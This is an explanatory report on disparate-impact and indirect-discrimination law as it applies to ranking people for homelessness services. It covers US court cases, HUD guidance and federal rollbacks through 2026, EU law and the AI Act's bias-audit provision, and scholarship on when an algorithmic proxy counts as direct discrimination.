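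A district judge agreed, but a federal appeals court reversed by two votes to one in May 2023. Asian Americans made up about 49 per cent of applicants and 54 per cent of those admitted, so the majority found that the policy did not disadvantage them compared with other groups. It also found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. Justices Alito and Thomas dissented because they thought the appeals court's approach would let officials discriminate against any group that still did better than others.

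The judges disagreed partly about whether to compare a group with other groups or with its own position under the old rule. Suppose a new tie-break in Allegheny County gave Black and white clients the same enrolment rate, 21 per cent, when 23.3 per cent of white clients had enrolled under the old rule. Under the majority's approach, white clients would not be disadvantaged, because they would be no worse off than Black clients. Under the dissenters' approach, the drop of about 2 percentage points would be a loss that could support a claim if the county had intended it.

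In July 2025, the Justice Department sent guidance on "unlawful proxies" to organisations that receive federal money. It warns against choosing neutral criteria because they correlate with race, or using them in order to help or harm a racial group. Its examples include "lived experience" requirements and recruiting in particular places because of their racial make-up. Under the guidance, even a programme for low-income students must not target areas or populations to achieve a racial result.

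The guidance is non-binding by its own terms, and it goes further than the case law clearly requires. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that housing authorities may use race-neutral tools to combat racial isolation, and that awareness of race does not by itself make a policy unlawful.

### What HUD has said about race in prioritisation

HUD has long told local homelessness systems that they cannot rank people by race, but its advice on reducing racial disparities has changed. In a 2020 answer about the pandemic, HUD said the systems may not use prioritisation to discriminate by race or another protected characteristic. But they could prioritise people with certain medical conditions, including sickle cell disease, which is much more common among Black Americans. They could also consider whether someone lacked insurance or a regular doctor. These neutral criteria might offset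 racial differences in diagnosis.

Other guidance from 2020 was more explicit about racial equity. According to *Changes to Coordinated Entry Prioritization to Support and Respond to COVID-19*, local systems cannot set priorities "based solely on protected classes" but "can and should" prioritize vulnerabilities created by inequities in other systems. The word "solely" left unclear whether race could be one factor among several.

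HUD says its 2026 funding notice prohibits spending federal funds on "any type of racial preferences", even in the name of diversity. According to a City of Long Beach memo, *Summary of FY 2026 CoC Competition and YDHP Grants NOFO* (2026), grants come with certifications and conditions about unlawful preferences for protected groups. The notice still lets projects favour elderly and disabled people, as HUD's *F2026 Continuum of Care (CoC) Notice of Funding Opportunity (NOFO) FAQ* explains.

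It is unclear how much of the notice will survive the ongoing litigation. On 7 August 2026, a federal judge found many of its selection criteria unlawful, including restrictions on diversity, according to NACo's *HUD releases funding opportunity for Continuum of Care Program*. An appeals court let HUD proceed temporarily on 16 September.

### Two lawsuits over one formula

An attempt to reduce a racial gap in King County, which includes Seattle, shows how an agency could face both challenges. The county used to rank households by their VI-SPDAT score, how long they said they had been homeless, and how long ago they had taken the assessment. Among families referred to housing in late 2017, the share who were white was larger at higher scores. A Black family could have challenged this formula for its disparate impact.

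The county then formed a group to revise it. According to *COVID-19 Homeless System Response Advancing Racial Equity through Assessments and Prioritization*, the group looked for questions that were related to vulnerability and that people of color answered differently from white people. For families, it gave less weight to the VI-SPDAT and to time spent homeless. It gave more weight to pregnancy, a caregiver's history of foster care, young children left unsupervised, and children who help with childcare.

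A white family that ranked lower under the new formula could use the group's records as evidence that the group chose these questions partly for their racial effect. The county could reply that every question also had to be related to vulnerability, and that it asked everyone the same questions. Its best evidence would be data showing that the new formula predicted harm at least as well as the old one. The same data would help against a disparate-impact claim by showing that the criteria serve a legitimate purpose.

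The timing of a change also matters legally. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better. The Court said an employer may do this only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. It also said employers may consider race when they design a test to be fair to everyone. *Ricci* is an employment case, but it suggests that a county would be safer revising its questions before it ranks people than reordering a list because of the list's racial makeup.

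Losing either lawsuit could also endanger a county's grants. HUD's *FY 2026 Continuum of Care Competition and Youth Homelessness Demonstration Program Grants* bars funding for applicants with unresolved judgments for violating the Fair Housing Act or other civil rights laws.

### Federal enforcement in late 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. The order made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* reports. It also directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing that liability and to reconsider current cases, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so agencies have been changing their own regulations.

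The first major change concerned Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations in a final rule effective 10 December 2025 (Federal Register). The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

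These changes took little away from private plaintiffs, who have had to prove intent under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling. But the Justice Department will no longer investigate disparate-impact claims, as Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) explain in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*. As a result, people who cannot afford a lawsuit can no longer turn to the department with these claims.

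On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed removing its Fair Housing Act rule, including the three-step test, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026), the current version dates from 2023 and was already under challenge in a federal appeals court, where HUD said in December 2025 that it planned to reconsider the rule. If HUD removes the rule, people could still sue under the Act itself, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision would stand. Lehman's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026) notes that courts would have to apply that decision without HUD's regulations.

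Lending law has changed more. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule, with an effective date of 21 July, that removed disparate impact from its regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued to overturn the rule on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Mortgage applicants may still be able to bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans.

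In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that some federal guidelines on disparate impact in hiring were unconstitutional because they gave too little weight to employers' intent. The opinion binds only the federal employment agency that requested it, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. If courts accepted similar reasoning for housing, it could threaten the Fair Housing Act claims that now survive.

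States can enforce their own laws regardless of what federal agencies do. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending and other fields, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. However, the 2025 executive order told the U.S. Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution*.

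### Indirect discrimination in Europe

In European Union law, the equivalent of disparate impact is called indirect discrimination. The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination in its student-grant checks. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers housing, prohibits a neutral criterion that puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is objectively justified by a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are "appropriate and necessary".

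The main difference from the American test is who has to address less discriminatory alternatives. In the United States, the plaintiff has to prove that one would work, whereas in Europe, once the claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to show that its criterion is necessary. Showing necessity is difficult if a less harmful criterion would also work. A European agency that prioritized people who had been homeless for a long time would therefore need its own evidence that other criteria worked less well.

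A 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice shows how the test applies to neighbourhoods. In a mostly Roma district, a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground, too high for residents to read, while elsewhere it placed them below two metres. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The court said this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin. Otherwise, it could be indirect discrimination, and the company would have to show that nothing less drastic would have prevented tampering. The shopkeeper who complained was not Roma, but the court held that the law protected her too because she suffered from the same measure.

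### Race data for audits

Proving any of these claims usually requires data on race. American homelessness agencies normally have these data, and the 2020 guidance that described Seattle's formula advised them to compare outcomes by race. The law bars lenders from asking applicants their race, with exceptions for mortgage reporting and for tests of the lenders' own compliance.

European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as race even in audits, but Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 makes a narrow exception. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems used to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits, may process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, keep it from other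 parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to organisations that use AI systems, and to systems that are not high-risk. It also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Even if extended, the permission might be useless in a case like the Dutch grants, because the AI Act does not cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, and the Dutch risk profile was a fixed table of points.

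### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

In Europe, a defendant can rarely justify direct discrimination, so it matters whether a proxy counts as direct or indirect discrimination. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), the legal scholars Jeremias Adams-Prassl and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth and the computer scientist Reuben Binns argue that lawyers have been too quick to treat algorithmic bias as indirect. They rely partly on a British case from 1990, *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*. The council gave free entry to its swimming pool to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The House of Lords ruled by three votes to two that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council only wanted to help pensioners.

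Weerts and colleagues, who include all three of these scholars, later proposed a test for algorithms based on capacity and use, the two elements of a proxy described earlier. The capacity must come from an inextricable link between the proxy and the protected characteristic. On this view, a model could discriminate directly even if nobody intended it to and no single feature was a perfect proxy.

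Others would keep direct discrimination narrower. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), expects most algorithmic bias to count as indirect discrimination, with exceptions such as deliberately hiding discrimination behind neutral data. Courts have also set limits. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a Danish lender had not discriminated by ethnic origin when it asked customers born outside the European Union and the European Free Trade Association for extra identification, because a person's country of birth was not enough to establish their ethnic origin. In 2018, the UK Supreme Court ruled that a bakery had not discriminated by sexual orientation when it refused to make a cake supporting gay marriage, because people of any orientation might support gay marriage.

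The narrow approach lets an agency defend a feature that predicts need well but happens to be more common in one group. Its weakness is that a model with hundreds of features might identify race almost perfectly and still not fall under the stricter rule, because some of its predictions are wrong. The housing criteria don't identify race nearly that accurately. In Allegheny County, more than nine in ten clients of each race had a disability, so even the broader theory would treat the disability requirement as a question of indirect discrimination.
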